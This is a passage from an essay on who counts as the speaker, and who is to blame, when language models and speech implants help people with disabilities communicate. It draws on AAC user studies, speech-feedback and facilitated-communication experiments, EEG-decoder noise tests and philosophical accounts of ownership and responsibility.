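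Finkelstein's *Breaking the Silence with Direct-Speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a 2022 study by Klein and colleagues, who asked people with neurological diseases about adding language models to implants. The participants supported models tailored to the individual, but feared that a biased model would block their familiar phrases and unusual word choices, and make it harder to talk differently to different people. There are no large collections of AAC users' language to train on, so a general model mostly learns how other people talk.

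When timing was critical, participants in *Why So Serious?* were willing to give up some control for speed. The researchers interviewed seven AAC users and then had five try four AI interfaces for making jokes in a live conversation. Weinberg, who led this study too, types fast but often finishes a joke after its moment has passed, and a late joke fails even if every word is his own. But five people is a small group, and someone who lets a model write a joke may not want it to write a statement to a doctor.

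Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, point out that a person with ALS may prefer to choose most of their own words early in the day and want whole-sentence suggestions later, when tired. They suggest that software could detect fatigue and offer longer predictions automatically. But the longest suggestions, which need the most checking, would then appear when the user has the least energy to check them. Frisch and colleagues have not tested the idea with AAC users, and they say that developers should design such features with those users.

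They also warn that other people may wrongly think the AI controls the message. Something like this happened to Weinberg, whose friends often read his screen as he typed. They saw suggestions he had not accepted and sometimes took them for his words. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The model supplied words in only about one message in 45, but its use made his friend doubt the rest too. He could hide the screen until he had finished, but the conversation would slow down because people could not read along.

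### The cost of waiting for exact words

At 8 words a minute, a ten-word reply takes 75 seconds. In that time, someone talking at 150 words a minute could say nearly 190 words. SpeakFaster's 10.4 words a minute would cut the wait to just under a minute, which is still far too slow for a lively conversation. Frisch and colleagues give 2 words a minute as an example of how slow text-based AAC can be, and at that speed the reply would take five minutes.

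A device can preserve every word its user chooses and still be too slow for him to take part in a conversation. If his family are deciding where to go on holiday, they may settle it before he can object and take his silence for agreement. They would then be wrong about what he thinks, even though the device changed none of his words. A ready-made "I'd rather not" may convey his view better than a precise objection that arrives after the decision.

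Frisch and colleagues note that a high rate of text entry can hide a loss of authentic voice. A user who always picks the closest available reply may seem talkative and cheerful while rarely saying quite what he means. His family might be less likely to notice this than silence, because nothing seems to be missing.

How much exactness a user should give up depends on the remark. Frisch and colleagues suggest one mode for talking with friends, designed to sound like the user, and another for medical appointments, designed to predict exactly what the user needs to say. Some people prepare messages in advance, which lets them choose every word without keeping anyone waiting. As Cai and colleagues point out, this sacrifices spontaneity, and it can't help with unexpected questions.

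A user with plenty of time can get a lot of help with wording and still check it closely. *Making my voice and owning its future*, by Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, describes how they wrote a research paper whose first author, Preece, uses AAC and does not read. For the passages in Preece's voice, they combined sentences Preece had composed earlier with things Preece said in their discussions. They edited these into sections of about a hundred words, read them together and rewrote them until Preece was satisfied. Smith can't do that while a friend waits for an answer, and the closest reply on the screen may be the only one he can give before the subject changes.

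## How to test whose words they are

The simplest way to find out whether a device's output matches what its user meant is to ask the user. But Casey Harrell's grades for his sentences are only as reliable as his ability to tell his own words from those the device supplied. Experiments on people without disabilities suggest that telling them apart is harder than it seems.

### Accepting a word one did not say

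Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, secretly changed what people heard themselves say. They analysed results from 78 Swedish speakers, who wore sound-isolating headphones that played their own voices back to them. Each had to name the colour of the letters in 250 colour names flashed on a screen. If "green" appeared in grey letters, for example, the right answer was "grey". The two words sound alike in Swedish ("grön" and "grå").

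During the session, the experimenter recorded the participant saying both words. Up to four times, when the participant said one word, the software blocked the sound and played the recording of the other. The screen then showed the question "What did you say?"

When the timing was almost perfect, participants detected only 32% of the swaps. That figure counts a swap as detected even if the participant was only vaguely confused, or remembered something odd only after the experimenter had explained the trick. Across all timings, 91 swaps went undetected, and in 77 of these (85%) the participant took the inserted word for their own.

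In 35 of the 77 cases, participants answered the question with the word they had heard. In the other 42, they still knew what they had meant to say and gave the right colour, but thought they were correcting a slip of the tongue. Harrell could make the same mistake if he meant "can't", saw "can" on the screen and blamed his own attempt at the word.

Lind and colleagues left out every swap after a participant's first detection, because someone who knows about the trick will listen for it. Critics objected to this and calculated a detection rate of 73% with those trials included. They also suspected that the colour task left people with too little attention to monitor their speech. In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) point out that the rate is 38% when only each participant's first swap is counted. Even on the critics' figure,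 more than a quarter of the swaps went undetected, although the speakers could feel their mouths forming a different word.

Lind and colleagues think that people often start talking without a detailed plan and work out what they have said partly by listening. If so, some sentences may have no exact intended wording to compare with a device's output. The experiment is weak evidence for this view, since every answer had a correct colour and many participants remembered it. It is better evidence that people will accept a wrong word if it is plausible and sounds like the right one. Harrell's device is likely to make such errors because it selects words that fit the sounds he attempts and form a likely sentence. The text stays on the screen, which helps him check it, but when he mouths words silently, he has no sound of his own to compare it with.

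### Crediting one's own answer to someone else

People also make the opposite mistake. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) had 19 students each rest two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", with a partner's fingers on top. The student heard 50 questions through headphones and tried to sense, from tiny muscle movements, which key the partner wanted to press. The partner worked for the researchers and heard no questions.

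The students still got 87% of the easy questions right, such as whether a year has 15 months. That knowledge can only have been their own. But when the researchers asked who had influenced the answers, the students gave the partner 36% of the credit on average, and every student gave the partner some.

Students' beliefs about the method affected how much credit they gave the partner. In a further experiment with 66 students, those who had watched a film presenting this kind of muscle reading as effective gave the partner 41% of the credit, compared with 24% among those who had watched a film debunking it. Both groups answered equally well. Students who only sat near the partner and tried to empathise, without touching, still gave the partner 32%.

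These percentages may be inflated, because the researchers had encouraged the students to think the method could work, and people marking a point on a line from 0 to 100% may avoid the ends. On the other hand, the students never saw their answers build up into sentences. Wegner and colleagues suspect that helpers who watch intelligent messages appear on a screen become more convinced that someone else is writing them.

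### Facilitated communication

The students' task was a simplified version of facilitated communication, which the teacher Rosemary Crossley devised for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that can prevent speech. A helper, called a facilitator, is supposed to steady the person's hand or arm, without guiding it, while the person points to letters on a keyboard. People who had never spoken seemed to type sentences and long reports this way.

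According to Skeptic, supporters of facilitated communication believed that many people with apparently severe learning difficulties had normal or high intelligence but couldn't express it because of a movement disorder. In the early 1990s thousands of people took workshops in the method, according to Baker in *Facilitated Communication*, and children who could not read seemed to be writing poetry. Education Week (1992) quoted a supporter as saying, "We are now allowing these kids to be part of the world", and described an educator who was comfortable using a new method before scientists had validated it.

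Supporters offered evidence from a 1991 study of 22 users in everyday settings, which reported individual spelling mistakes, unusual phrases and knowledge of things their helpers were thought not to know. But two people struggling over one keyboard could produce odd spellings whichever of them is composing the message. And unless someone controls what the helper knows, a surprising fact in the text could have come from the helper.

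### The message-passing test

Researchers can settle the question by giving the user information that the helper doesn't have. They show only the user a picture, say of a cup, and the pair then type what it was. If the pair type "cup", the word must have come from the user.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the user may be tired or may not know the word. So the researchers also run trials in which both people see the same picture. If the pair succeed on these but fail when only the user has seen the picture, the difficulty of the task can't explain the failure.

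The most informative trials show the user and the helper different pictures without telling them so. If the user sees a cup and the helper sees a bus, typing "cup" suggests that the user chose the word, and typing "bus" suggests that the helper did. In 1993 Wheeler and colleagues ran such trials with a screen between the two. No pair typed the name of the user's picture when the helper had seen a different one.

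One objection was that researchers had tested only a few cases, and that facilitated communication might work for other people. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, responded by testing all 11 pupils who used it in the schools of a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The pupils had been typing this way for one to three years. In a pilot session, one of them was asked why he did not type with just anyone, and he produced a reply in faultless Finnish saying that he wanted to be sure people understood him correctly.

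Supporters had also argued that tests made users anxious and that some users had trouble finding an exact word on demand. So the school's own speech therapist ran the sessions in familiar rooms, with helpers the pupils knew. The helpers closed their eyes instead of sitting behind a screen, and the researchers accepted approximate spellings and similar words.

The pairs of pupil and helper got 81 out of 100 items right when the helper knew the answer, but only 3 out of 190 even partly right when the helper did not. In 72 trials the pupil and the helper had read different words, and 35 of the typed answers contained the helper's word. For a picture of a sleeping rabbit, the helpers saw only the cue "sleeps". Four of the pairs typed "sleeps" or that a girl was sleeping, and none mentioned a rabbit.

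The researchers also turned the keyboard face down while the helpers' eyes were shut. Two pupils turned it back over, but with the others, the typing continued on the blank surface.

The results also undermine the idea that a movement disorder was holding the pupils back. Eight out of ten could point to pictures on request without any help, but only two could point to the right letters. Those two could write short words on their own and did worse with a helper. One typed "Teddyeats honey" in Finnish by herself but typed nonsense with a helper.

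*Facilitated Communication* (2018), a position statement from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, concludes from several systematic reviews that the helper writes the messages. The helpers need not be dishonest, and Wegner's students had no reason to lie either.

The mistake has done serious harm. Disability Scoop's *Speech Professionals Denounce Controversial Communication Methods* describes a couple whose autistic daughter appeared to type that they had sexually abused her. The parents went to jail and the children spent months in foster care before police and prosecutors admitted that she could not communicate at all. Baker puts the share of facilitated children whose typing included an accusation of sexual abuse at about 8%, though that figure is hard to check. A helper's guess cannot show whether a child has been abused. Users also lose time they could have spent on methods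 that work.

The National Autism Center (2026) warns that approaches like facilitated communication have come back under new names, including Spelling to Communicate and the Rapid Prompting Method. *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method* (2026), from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, lists national organisations that support neither method.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network opposes ASHA's position. It objects to the presumption that nothing people type this way is their own, calls the evidence incomplete, and fears for the rights of people who do not speak. Wrongly dismissing someone's words would be a grave harm, and results from 11 Finnish pupils can't rule out every exception. But a person who is the author should be able to communicate one hidden word, and decades of controlled trials have not produced a convincing case. ASHA's statement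 does not apply to people who type independently.

### What carries over to speech decoders

Like a helper, a language model can finish a sentence from a few clues, and what it adds reads as smoothly as what the user supplied. If the model also receives the question, a sensible answer is weak evidence that the user composed it, just as "ball" proves little when the helper has seen the ball. This applies to Bradford Smith's app, because Grok receives what his friends say before it offers him replies.

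But Harrell's decoder has passed what amounts to a message-passing test, which facilitated communication fails. When he tried to say sentences that researchers showed him, the decoder got nearly every word right without access to them. With so many possible words, a language model could not have scored that well by guessing. Doubts about helpers are therefore no reason to think that the words from a device like Harrell's are not the user's own.

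Researchers can also examine a decoder more closely than a human helper, who can't repeat a session with her expectations removed. They can replay the same brain recording as often as they like, with a different language model or with none, and see which words change.

A system can score well on average on prompted sentences and still be biased towards likely wording. A better test would include pairs such as "I can come on Friday" and "I can't come on Friday", and report errors that reverse the meaning separately from trivial ones. The sentences should also be new to the system, so that it can't score well by recognising them from its training data.

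Researchers also learn little from prompted sentences about what happens when Harrell chooses his own words. They could show him a short film that nobody else in the room had seen, have him describe it through the device, and ask a listener questions about the plot. If the listener thought a woman had called her brother when he had called her, researchers would catch the mistake even if Harrell had marked the sentence correct. The test would measure semantic accuracy, the match between what he meant and what the device said, without relying on his memory of his exact words.

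### Feeding a decoder noise

Another way to find out how much the user contributes is to replace the user's signal with random noise. If the noise fits every sentence equally badly, the language model's prior alone determines which sentence the device prints, and the result may be a fluent sentence that nobody tried to say.

A decoder that produces fluent output from noise can still be useful if its output matches the intended sentences better with the real signal than with noise. If the match is no better, the signal is contributing nothing.

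Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, ran this comparison on systems designed to produce text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained each system on either EEG or random numbers, then tested it on either EEG or random numbers. A system that has learned to read brain signals should do well only when it is both trained and tested on EEG.

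They also examined teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the system the correct words up to each point in the sentence, instead of the ones it has produced itself. This is a normal training method, but in a test it gives the system most of the answer. Someone using the system to communicate could not supply the correct words, because they are what the system is supposed to work out.

The table gives results for a system built on the language model BART. The BLEU-1 score is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence.

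| Trained on | Tested on | Score when the system writes alone | Score with the correct earlier words supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 14.2 | 39.7 |

The system did no better with EEG signals than with noise, and supplying the correct words nearly tripled its score. Systems built on two other language models gave similar results. EEG never beat noise by more than about 1.5 points in any test.

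In one example, a person read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous, and the system wrote from the EEG, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." A system trained and tested on random numbers wrote that a man had studied at the University of Virginia and earned a degree in political science. Both sentences are good English and sound like Wikipedia, which was part of the training material.

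*NeuSpeech* (2024) shows that a decoder using magnetic recordings of brain activity can make fluent errors, as EEG decoders can. Some of the decoder's Dutch sentences matched the original exactly, but for a sentence about a firm celebrating its tenth anniversary, it produced one about a skinny drunkard avoiding a bouncer. A reader who didn't know the originals couldn't tell which output to trust.

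EEG may still contain some trace of language, despite the failure of these systems. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the same reading data and also found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They then recorded people reading a sentence and silently recalling it, with each sentence repeated 4 or 16 times over several days. This time they measured how closely the models' output correlated with a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning, rather than having the models generate text. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 for real recordings and no higher than 0.07 for noise.

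So the signal made a difference, but a correlation of 0.17 is far too low for readable sentences. Participants also repeated the same sentences, so the models may have been recognising familiar ones, which is easier than decoding new ones.

Shuffling is a stricter test than noise. Researchers give the decoder a real recording from a different sentence, so it can't fail merely because the input looks nothing like brain activity. The accuracy of Harrell's decoder on prompted sentences already shows that his signal matters. Testing it on noise and on recordings of him at rest would instead measure how often the device puts words on the screen when he isn't trying to speak.

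### Measuring the user's share in bits

Information theory offers a way to estimate how much of a sentence's wording the user supplied. The less probable a choice was, the more information it conveys. If a model gave the words W a probability of P(W), then a user who types them conveys

−log₂ P(W) bits

A choice with a probability of one half conveys 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another.

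Suppose an app offers three replies, and the user can pick one or reject them all. His choice conveys an average of at most 2 bits, which it reaches when all four outcomes are equally likely. If he picks the top reply 85% of the time and each of the other three outcomes occurs 5% of the time, the average falls to about 0.85 bits.

Now suppose he types a ten-word sentence, and the model gave each word a probability of 1/16. Each word conveys 4 bits. The sentence had a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, and conveys 40 bits. If the app had offered the same sentence as one of its three suggestions, he could have selected it with about 2 bits, or 5% of the information needed to specify it from scratch.

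The measure also picks out small words that matter. In the woman's email to her council, typing "will" (probability 0.5) would convey 1 bit and typing "might" (probability 0.1) about 3.3 bits. She would have had to supply more information to write "might", which would have kept her claim as mild as her opinion.

For a speech decoder, the calculation has to allow for an unclear signal. The information that the signal adds in favour of a word is

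log₂ [P(W | signal) / P(W)]

where P(W | signal) is the word's probability once the device has taken the brain activity into account. In the earlier example, where Harrell means "can't" but the device prints "can", his signal lowers the probability of "can" from 3/4 to 2/3, which gives −0.17 bits. A negative number means that the user's own signal counted against the word on the screen, so a device that calculated it could mark such words for checking.

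The result depends on which model is used. A better model would assign the same sentence a higher probability, so the user's contribution would come out as fewer bits even though he had typed the same thing. Tobias Weinberg's contribution to a typical remark would be smaller under his personal model than under a general one, because the remark was typical of him. Spelling mistakes cause the reverse problem. "Buisness" is less probable than "business", so it counts for more bits without adding anything to the claim.

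Measuring how much information a person supplied has a deeper limit. Suppose the councillor asks the woman whether she really maintains that the closure will drive small shops out of business, and she answers "yes". If "yes" and "no" were equally likely, she has conveyed 1 bit. But she has also asserted the whole claim, in words that her email program and the councillor chose, so he can fairly ask her for evidence.

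Since so much can depend on a single bit, it is worth checking that it came from the user. If the user can answer only yes or no, a tester could privately tell them ten facts, then have someone who doesn't know those facts ask ten questions about them, with "yes" and "no" equally likely to be right each time. The chance of guessing all ten answers correctly is 1 in 1,024.

A person can also convey a lot of information without asserting anything. When Harrell repeats a sentence that researchers have put on a screen, nearly every word the decoder gets right may depend on his signal, but he isn't claiming that the sentence is true.

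## When the user counts as the speaker, and what the user is to blame for

Harrell's prompted sentences show that measuring a user's share of the words can't settle whether he is the speaker. Philosophers who write about such cases have mostly asked instead whether the user endorses the sentence, how much control he had over it, and whether the device was speaking on his behalf. Their answers differ in four cases.

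The first case is the woman's email to her council, except that a week later she believes the suggested claim about small shops. In the second case, a man texts his sister that a pharmacy is not open on Sundays. He mistypes "not", his phone changes it to "now", and he sends the message without reading it. She makes a long trip for medicine and finds the pharmacy shut. In the third, Harrell tries to tell a colleague "I did not approve the budget", and his device produces "I did approve the budget". *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity* (Rainey, 2022) describes the fourth. A man with a speech implant is sitting through a long conference talk and thinks, "When will this end?" His brain activity is so similar to that of deliberate speech that the device says the question aloud.

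### Two kinds of accuracy

Maslen and Rainey's account of what makes device speech a user's own begins with accuracy. A device is technically accurate if each stage of its processing matches the one before, so that it picks up the right brain activity, works out which mouth and tongue movements go with it, and produces the sounds those movements would have made. Semantic accuracy is the match between what the user wanted to say and what the device said.

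Technical accuracy helps with semantic accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. If Harrell's attempt at "not" produces a faint signal, a device that follows the signal accurately may leave the word out. Maslen and Rainey cite a concern from a 2018 paper by Rainey that output can diverge from intention as a system interprets more of the signal. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a review, reports the opposite argument, that a language model brings the output closer to what users intend because decoding from brain signals alone is still so imperfect. That is probably true of the average sentence, but it doesn't help decide who the speaker is when the model has changed a sentence.

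Semantic accuracy can be hard to judge when a speaker has no finished sentence in mind. Someone may firmly intend to disagree with a colleague but choose the words only while speaking. Maslen and Rainey call this a hazy intention and note that some philosophers doubt there is any fact about whether the device's output matches it.

Intentions to move are usually clearer than intentions to speak. The user of a wheelchair controlled by brain signals wants to reach the other side of the room, and anyone can see whether she got there. She may be glad to let the chair steer round a table, because the exact route hardly matters to her. In speech, the exact wording often matters a great deal, because it can make the refusal of an invitation sound warm or cold. Maslen and Rainey conclude that speech users need plenty of guidance control, or control over the wording as the sentence proceeds. They also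 need executory control, or control over whether the device says anything at all.

A hazy intention can still be definite about the main point. Harrell may not have decided between "I did not approve the budget" and "that wasn't me", but he has decided to deny it, so "I did approve the budget" is wrong either way. Simple requests are clearer still, since a request for water has a goal almost as definite as reaching the far side of the room. Freudenburg and colleagues distinguish using a speech device as an instrument, for example to tell a carer what one needs, from using it to express opinions and emotions.

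### Ownership as endorsement

Maslen and Rainey argue that accuracy is not what makes a sentence the user's own, because people sometimes disown words they meant to say or accept as their own words they didn't mean to say. Someone can say exactly what she intended and then add, "I don't know why I said that." She can also hear a friend make her point better than she could and reply, "You took the words out of my mouth."

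Under their definition, the user owns what the device said if she would endorse it as fitting her character after thinking critically about it, knowing that the device influenced it in various ways. Her character here means the values, desires and beliefs she has had over time. If the content doesn't fit, she can still own it if she could give other reasons for endorsing it, for instance that new evidence has changed her mind.

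For the user to own a sentence, it is enough that she would endorse its content if she reflected on it, so she can own a stock phrase she barely thought about. She also doesn't have to feel that she produced the sentence. Users of a robotic arm can feel estranged from its movements while being satisfied that it did what they intended, and Maslen and Rainey treat such feelings as separate from ownership. They add that anyone checking a user's wishes about an important decision should apply a stricter standard, because a user can own a sentence without others being sure that she does.

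Maslen and Rainey also suggest that past authorship and endorsement could be enough for ownership now, even if the device predicted most of the sentence. This matters for Bradford Smith, who wants a model that answers with his opinions. If the model repeats a view he has long defended and still holds, he owns the reply. But if he has come to doubt the view, he would reject the reply on reflection, and it is hard to see how his earlier agreement with the view could make the reply his. It seems better to treat his past statements as evidence of what he would endorse today.

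Ownership doesn't by itself make someone the speaker. If a stranger wrote the council a letter that the woman would endorse in every detail, it would still be the stranger's letter. She asserts its claims only if she puts them forward herself or publicly adopts them.

### Blame for producing a sentence and blame for its content

Responsibility depends on how much control the user had and what she could foresee. Even without full control, a user who knows that a device sometimes goes wrong can be at fault for how she uses it. Maslen and Rainey conclude that a user may be to blame for producing an utterance without being to blame for its particular content.

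Suppose a man's device has been turning stray thoughts into speech all morning. He leaves it on during a funeral, and it says something insulting about the dead woman. He is to blame for leaving it on, since he could foresee that it might speak, and he owes the family an apology for being careless. But it would be unfair to call him cruel if he neither meant the insult nor agrees with it.

When someone blurts out an insult and then takes it back, listeners often assume that the insult revealed something about that person. Maslen and Rainey leave open whether this assumption is justified even in ordinary speech. The assumption is less safe when a program may have chosen the words.

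A user can often foresee that a device will make mistakes, but not which ones. In his final ratings, Harrell marked 7.7% of his sentences at home as incorrect. If such errors occurred independently, about 80% of 20-sentence batches would contain at least one. So he knows that some of his sentences will be wrong, but has no particular reason to expect his device to drop the "not" from an answer about a budget. How carefully he should check depends on what is at stake. It would be unreasonable to expect him to double-check a remark about the weather, but much more reasonable if he is authorising a payment.

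Maslen and Rainey argue that predictive text gives its user more control than a continuous synthetic voice does, because she has a draft to check. A texter who doesn't look at the draft therefore has less of an excuse for an error than the user of a continuous synthetic voice, who had no chance to check.

Maslen and Rainey also see a danger in users hearing themselves talk, because a user may infer what he thinks from words that the device chose. They present this as a problem for real-time speech, but the experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that it remains when users can review a draft. Reading a sentence before sending it helps users catch a wrong word, but is much less reliable for noticing that the sentence has changed their minds.

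### Identifying with the act

In a 2011 article that Maslen and Rainey quote, the legal scholar Nita Farahany sets a stricter condition for blame. She argues that brain–machine interfaces make it possible to separate the intention to act, the action and the actor's identification with it, and that freedom of action requires all three. The actor must recognise the action as his own, and an objective onlooker must agree. If either condition fails, praise and blame are inappropriate.

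The onlooker is useful because speakers can be wrong about what they said. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, some speakers accepted as their own a word that the experimenter knew they hadn't said. Similarly, if Harrell assumed that he had left out the "not" himself, someone with access to his device's records could correct him.

The condition that the actor must identify with the action is harder to defend. Maslen and Rainey reply that a person could knowingly control a device, even if imperfectly, and still feel estranged from what it does. That feeling would be a reason to investigate how the action came about, but it wouldn't automatically excuse the person. The condition would also excuse much ordinary carelessness. The man who sent his sister to a closed pharmacy doesn't recognise "now open" as his claim, yet she has good reason to be annoyed with him.

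### The power to prevent and disavow

In a 2022 paper, Rainey focuses on control, adapting a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their theory, people are responsible for actions that come from their own way of responding to reasons, which they have come to accept as theirs over time, even if they couldn't have done otherwise. A speech implant complicates this because signal processing and a language model come between the user's reasons and the sentence. The sentence may reflect how people generally talk more than why the user wanted to speak. Rainey compares device speech to the ripple from a stone thrown into a lake, which is a consequence of the throw rather than part of it.

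The user therefore also needs regulative control, the ability to prevent an outcome as well as cause it. Rainey argues that the user must, in particular, be able to disavow a sentence that only appears to be theirs.

In one version of the conference case, the thought "When will this end?" comes to the man unbidden. In the other, he thinks it deliberately, out of frustration, but means to keep it to himself. He doesn't intend to be rude in either version, and the device hasn't malfunctioned. The words are also ambiguous, since he might be eager to ask a question, or hungry and aware of a buffet next door. The audience will probably hear an insult, so he needs a way to tell them he didn't mean one.

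However, users could abuse the power to disavow. A man who did mean to insult the speaker could blame his implant, and the audience would have no way to tell. A denial would be more credible if a record of the device's processing supported it or if the remark was out of character. Disavowal also comes after the speaker has heard the insult. Rainey suggests letting the user hear each sentence before anyone else does.

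*A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* (Rainey, 2023) argues that a different problem remains even when the user has chosen every word. The user's reasons for operating the device in a certain way can differ from their reasons for saying something. For example, a user who wants to say "That's some seriously strong espresso" might settle for "What a powerful little coffee" because he knows his device makes unpleasant "s" sounds. Another might imagine saying the nonsense phrase "Lettuce no watch youth ink" because it makes the device produce a clearer "Let us know what you think". A third might accept a language model's predictions, although they don't match his dialect, because that is easier than working against them.

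Rainey concludes that people may own such speech less fully, and that using a speech device is better understood as a new way of communicating than as a continuation of ordinary speech. The coffee example only weakly supports the first conclusion, because the user still claims that the coffee is strong and would stand by that. He has lost his preferred phrasing, as people do when they speak a foreign language with a limited vocabulary, a constraint Rainey also mentions.

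The argument is stronger when the device restricts what a person can claim. If Smith lay awake worrying and picks "Badly, I was in pain" from his app's suggestions, he endorses it only as the best reply available, and on reflection he would say it was false. Rainey recommends that listeners interpret device users more charitably than other speakers, which seems wise here.

### The device as a spokesperson

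A user could also be bound by a device's words as a politician is bound by a press secretary's. Ludwig's account of proxy assertion includes rules for when the person represented, the principal, may take the words back. A principal who gave his spokesperson a fixed message can disavow anything she adds, and one who left the wording to her can disavow details more specific than anything he intended. In April 2017, President Trump's spokesman Sean Spicer claimed that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, and people did not take the administration to be committed to that claim. A principal can also adopt the words afterwards, and others may treat his silence as agreement if he knows what his spokesperson said and has had a chance to object.

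These rules suit speech devices fairly well. Harrell could reject "I did approve the budget" outright. A user who meant to decline an invitation could disown the word "regrettably" if the device had supplied it, but he would still have declined. The rule about silence needs more care, because a politician can issue a correction quickly, whereas someone who produces 8 words a minute may have to choose between correcting an error and answering the next question. If he lets the error pass, his silence is much weaker evidence that he agrees.

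Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea of a proxy to machines well before today's language models. Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk in sentences that perhaps no person has ever considered. Nickel counts such a system as an author, but it can't vouch for what it produces or answer for a mistake. The speaker's role is therefore divided between the machine, which supplies the content and form, and a person or company, which holds ultimate responsibility. Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy whole wheat flour without specifying a brand. She chooses the bag, but as long as she has done the job adequately, he is the one who must explain the purchase.

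Not every language program is an author by this standard. According to Nickel, software that translates or summarises mostly passes on an existing message, because it makes no observations or inferences beyond its source. Harrell's decoder is therefore closer to a medium, since it is meant to recover a sentence he is already trying to say. Smith's app composes an answer to what his friend has said, which makes it closer to an author. A decoder that drops a "not" has failed as a medium, and it would be odd to call it an author because of a mistake.

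The comparison with a human spokesperson is less helpful for assigning blame. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues that the principal is the author of a proxy's action only if the proxy stays within the authority she was given. A proxy who exceeds that authority becomes the author and has to make up for the damage. She can take on that duty because she is an agent who accepted the role. A device is not an agent and cannot accept a role, so when it exceeds what its user authorised, there is no spokesperson to blame. The user can disavow the sentence, but someone may still have to make up for the damage.

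### Shared authorship

The user and the machine might also be joint authors. Preece and colleagues show how joint authorship can work between people. In their paper, bold type marks the passages in Preece's voice, which use "I". Two of the other authors drafted the rest, and then all four reviewed and edited it together. Any of them could object to a sentence before publication, and a reader can ask any of them to defend it afterwards.

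A language model may contribute as many words as a human co-author, but nobody can hold it accountable for them. Calling it a co-author may accurately describe who produced the wording without changing who asserted the claim. Even then, the term has no clear boundary. Nickel observes that when people adapt a story they have heard, there is no obvious point at which they become its co-authors.

Sharing authorship doesn't divide the blame either. When Garcia-Godinez says that people who act together share responsibility, he means that two people can both be responsible for the whole action, not that each has half of the responsibility. The woman wouldn't be only half to blame for a false claim just because her email program had written half of it.

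### The views applied to the four cases

The table applies each view to the four cases. Most of the answers are inferences, because the philosophers did not discuss all of these cases.

| View | Suggestion the writer later believes | Unread autocorrection | Decoder drops "not" | Private thought spoken aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Maslen and Rainey) | She owns it if she would endorse it knowing the program's part | He doesn't own it, but is to blame for not checking | He doesn't own it, and is to blame only if he was careless | He may own the content, but didn't choose to say it |
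| Identification (Farahany) | It is hers if an onlooker agrees | He escapes blame because he doesn't identify with it | He escapes blame unless he and an onlooker both accept it as his | He escapes blame because he didn't intend to speak |
| Control (Rainey) | It is hers, since she could have deleted it | He must answer for it, since he could have stopped it | It is not his if he could neither stop nor disavow it | It is not his if he could neither stop nor disavow it |
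| Spokesperson (Ludwig) | She approved the exact words, so they bind her | He can disavow it | He can disavow it | He authorised nothing, so it doesn't bind him |
| Shared authorship | Both supplied words, but only she asserted the claim | The phone supplied one word, which reversed the claim | The machine's contribution is the error | The words are all his, so there is nothing to share |

The woman's email is the least disputed case. She asserted the claim when she sent the email, so coming to believe it later affects only whether she owns the claim.

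In the autocorrection case, the man didn't lie, because he never meant to tell his sister that the pharmacy was open. But he chose to send her a message he hadn't read, knowing that she might act on it. Maslen and Rainey's distinction gives the right result here, since he is to blame for carelessness and not for trying to mislead her. She was entitled to rely on the message, so he should correct it as soon as he notices the mistake.

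Whether Harrell is to blame for the missing "not" depends on whether he had a chance to catch it. If the sentence appeared on his screen and he chose to have it read aloud, his position is similar to the texter's, though checking takes him more effort. If the device spoke the sentence immediately, he is more like someone whose interpreter made a mistake. Either way, if he notices the error and could easily correct it, but lets his colleague go on believing he approved the budget, the false claim becomes his.

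The private thought is the hardest case for the view that endorsement is enough to make a person the speaker. The man may firmly believe that the talk is too long and have excellent reasons. The words are his, and the device reproduced them correctly. But he didn't tell anyone, and a person can think something rude without being rude to anyone. Maslen and Rainey call such speech semantically accurate if it matches the thought word for word. However, they define accurate speech as speech that matches what the user wanted to say, and this man didn't want to say anything. Being the speaker therefore requires executory control as well as words that the person would endorse.

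### Why credit and blame can differ

AI help may reduce a person's credit more than her blame. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, starts from traditional theories of blame, in which recklessness or negligence can make someone responsible for a bad outcome she didn't intend. To deserve credit for a good outcome, she has to do more, such as make an effort or show talent. A writer who leaves the work to a program shows less of both, but she can be just as negligent. Julian Koplin, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2023) that people should be accountable for the accuracy of the AI-generated text they use.

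With the email to the council, for example, the woman deserves only a little of any praise for its confident prose, but if the claim about small shops is false, she is as much to blame as if she had typed every word.

Speech implants can reverse the asymmetry between credit and blame that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe. If Harrell makes a good joke and his decoder gets it right, he deserves all the credit, because the joke was his idea and the decoder only worked out his words. If the decoder drops a "not" before he can react, he is less to blame than someone who said the wrong thing unaided. The original asymmetry seems to depend on the tool doing some of the thinking and on the user being able to check the result.

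Smith's app is closer to the email program in both respects. He deserves little credit for the bouquet of carrots, but if the app suggested something cruel and he chose to pass it on, he would be fully to blame because he had read it first.

The kind of effort also matters. Someone who types with his eyes may spend several minutes on a sentence that another person could say in seconds. His persistence deserves admiration, but it doesn't give him credit for an argument that a model wrote. If he worked out the argument himself, it is just as much his even when a program saved him most of the keystrokes.

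### When the tool caused the endorsement

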